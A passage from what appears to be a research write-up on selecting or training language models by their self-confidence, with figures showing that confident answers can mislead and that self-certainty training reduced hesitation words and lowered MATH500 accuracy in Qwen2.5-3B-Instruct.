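0.99ⁿ − 0.80ⁿ

This rises from 19% with one answer to about 82% with 15, then falls to 53% with 64. It falls because a rare wrong answer is the most confident, as in the earlier example with 2% degenerate answers.

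In both the experiment with bands of tokens and the filtering by Fu and colleagues, the uncertain parts of an answer seem to be a safer guide than the confident ones. The filtering worked better on average when it used the least confident window than when it used overall confidence.

Training on confidence may remove useful hesitation, just as selecting confident steps may. Zhang and colleagues counted 14 words such as "but", "wait", "if" and "suppose", which became less frequent after training in all four models they checked. Selection could have this effect only within one solution, but every training update affects how the model answers all later questions, so a small bias can build up.

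The most direct comparison uses Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which Legrand and colleagues also used to test early selection. Training the model on self-certainty lowered its MATH500 accuracy at every checkpoint, from 63.6% to 49.6% after 80 updates, but selecting its reasoning steps by self-certainty raised accuracy on the same benchmark. We therefore can't infer how many steps of selection are safe from the point at which training starts to do harm.
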